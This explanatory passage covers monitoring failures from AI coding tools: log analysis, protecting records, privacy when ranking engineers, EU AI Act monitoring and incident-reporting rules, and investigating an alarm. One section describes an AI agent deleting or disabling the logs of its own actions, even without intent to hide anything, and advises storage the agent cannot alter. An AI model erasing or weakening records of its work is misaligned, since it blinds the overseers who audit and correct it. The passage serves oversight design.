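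Customers' logs can also reveal a decline before the supplier confirms it. The personal blog cozypet recounts that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with more than 234,000 tool calls and found that performance had fallen from an earlier baseline. The analysis began after people had become suspicious, so it is weaker evidence than a chart that was already tracking performance. But it was possible only because the logs from before the decline still existed.

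### Keeping the logs out of the AI's reach

An AI agent with permission to change a company's systems may also be able to change the records of what it did. It could do so without trying to hide anything. An agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs, and one told to speed up a program might switch off its logging.

The code host and deployment tool should therefore write the records and store them where the agent's account may be able to add entries but can't alter or delete them. Comparing the records with the AI supplier's usage figures would reveal deleted entries as well as broken tracking.

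An agent's own account of its work is still useful for understanding an error, but it should not determine the label or the outcome.

### Privacy and the ranking of staff

If a manager used the same records to rank engineers by how often their changes fail, most engineers' positions would depend largely on luck. Suppose 200 engineers each make ten changes a week for 50 weeks, and every change has a 2% chance of failing. They would average ten failures each, but by chance alone the unluckiest would have about 19 and the luckiest about three. A manager who used the ranking to reward and punish them would be treating equally skilled people differently.

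Engineers who expect to be ranked have reasons to avoid risky tasks, report fewer near misses and argue over the cause of every incident. If they did, the records would get worse and the company could no longer detect a rise in failures.

Most of the analysis doesn't need names. To find out whether reviewers are overloaded, the company needs to know that reviewer 117 approved 30 changes on Tuesday, but not who that is. It can store the list matching numbers to names separately, allow access only for stated reasons, and publish results for whole teams. A written rule against using the records in performance reviews would also help if managers follow it.

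Conversations with AI tools need more protection than the other fields, since engineers may paste in customers' details or confidential plans. The company could delete the text after a few months and keep the rest of the record for years. Without the text, however, failures would be harder to investigate, as Anthropic's difficulty in examining conversations shows. One compromise is to let engineers submit a conversation when they report a problem.

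### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems used in employment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in some regulated products. A coding assistant at an online shop would not normally count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's life. Under *Article 73*, providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities by deadlines that run from when the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident.

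| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The starting date of these duties is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which keep the general starting date of August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the two articles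 already apply to some product-related systems. That reading follows the wording, but it gives providers duties for a category of systems whose definition does not yet apply.

Guidance is also incomplete. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, after the law's August 2 deadline. Its guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by September 2, 2027.

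Organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That may be enough to investigate a single incident, but it is too short for many of the comparisons described here. Without AI labels, the company in the running example needed 40 weeks of data from before it adopted AI and another 40 from after, and some software defects take years to surface.

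### What severity thresholds and news databases miss

According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance counts an incident as serious if it involves death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of fundamental rights. Almost none of the 200 extra failures a year in the running example would qualify, even if the AI tool were a high-risk system.

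Even if every failure were serious, the law's causal test would create a second difficulty. Providers report an incident once they establish a link to the AI system, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. In the running example, 20 of the 24 weekly failures among AI-assisted changes would have happened anyway. If AI prevented no failures, each of the 24 has a one-in-six chance of being due to AI. A provider judging them one at a time could reasonably dismiss them all, even though AI caused four every week. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is better suited to finding such a rise because it covers performance over time, but its text does not specifically require failure rates.

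Some of the most relevant incidents will be reported through other systems instead. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only violations of fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance takes a similar approach to sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. This avoids reporting the same injury twice, but anyone counting AI incidents would have to combine data from several systems, which may record AI's role differently.

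Public databases such as the OECD's monitor have no legal threshold, but they rely on news coverage, and journalists report failures that are large, strange or at a famous company. If one failure in 5,000 made the news, the 200 extra failures a year would produce one extra story every 25 years. The number of entries also depends on how interested journalists are in AI, and there is no count of the times AI was used without incident.

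These databases are better for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the EU's draft guidance aims to align with the OECD's monitor. Common definitions would make incidents easier to compare across countries, but would not supply the missing denominator.

### After an alarm

When a chart signals, the company should first copy the relevant logs, so that its next steps don't destroy evidence. If the failures are doing serious harm, it may have to undo a recent update before it knows the cause. Otherwise it can check the possible explanations in order: the data, the mix of work, the process, and finally individuals.

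Suppose the CUSUM chart signals after failures have averaged 44 a week for 17 weeks, instead of the usual 40. The analysts check for recording errors first, because these are often quick to check and one that explained the whole rise would make the rest of the investigation unnecessary. They look for a new incident form, a changed definition of failure, duplicate entries and a break in the tracking of AI use. They find that a new monitoring tool logs about one failure a week that engineers used to repair without reporting, which leaves about three of the four extra weekly failures unexplained.

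The mix of work has also changed. The company used to make 400 high-risk changes a week, which failed 6% of the time, and 1,600 low-risk ones, which failed 1% of the time. It now makes 420 high-risk changes and 1,580 low-risk ones. At the old failure rates, the new mix would produce 41 failures a week instead of 40, so it explains one of the additional failures.

The remaining two a week might come from the process. The analysts note when the CUSUM was last at zero and look for anything that changed around then, such as a new version of the AI tool, longer review queues, a broken test server or departing staff. The excess may also be chance. Two extra failures a week come to 34 over 17 weeks, and the total number of failures over that period typically varies by about 26 through chance alone. If an AI update is the main suspect, the company can restore the old version for a random half of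 its teams and compare the two halves.

The company should examine individuals last, because there is usually little evidence about any one person and a mistaken accusation does lasting harm. Five family doctors in West Sussex had high patient death rates, most likely because many of their patients lived in nursing homes. If one engineer's changes still fail unusually often after the earlier checks, the company should compare that person's tools, assignments and reviewers with everyone else's before it questions their competence.
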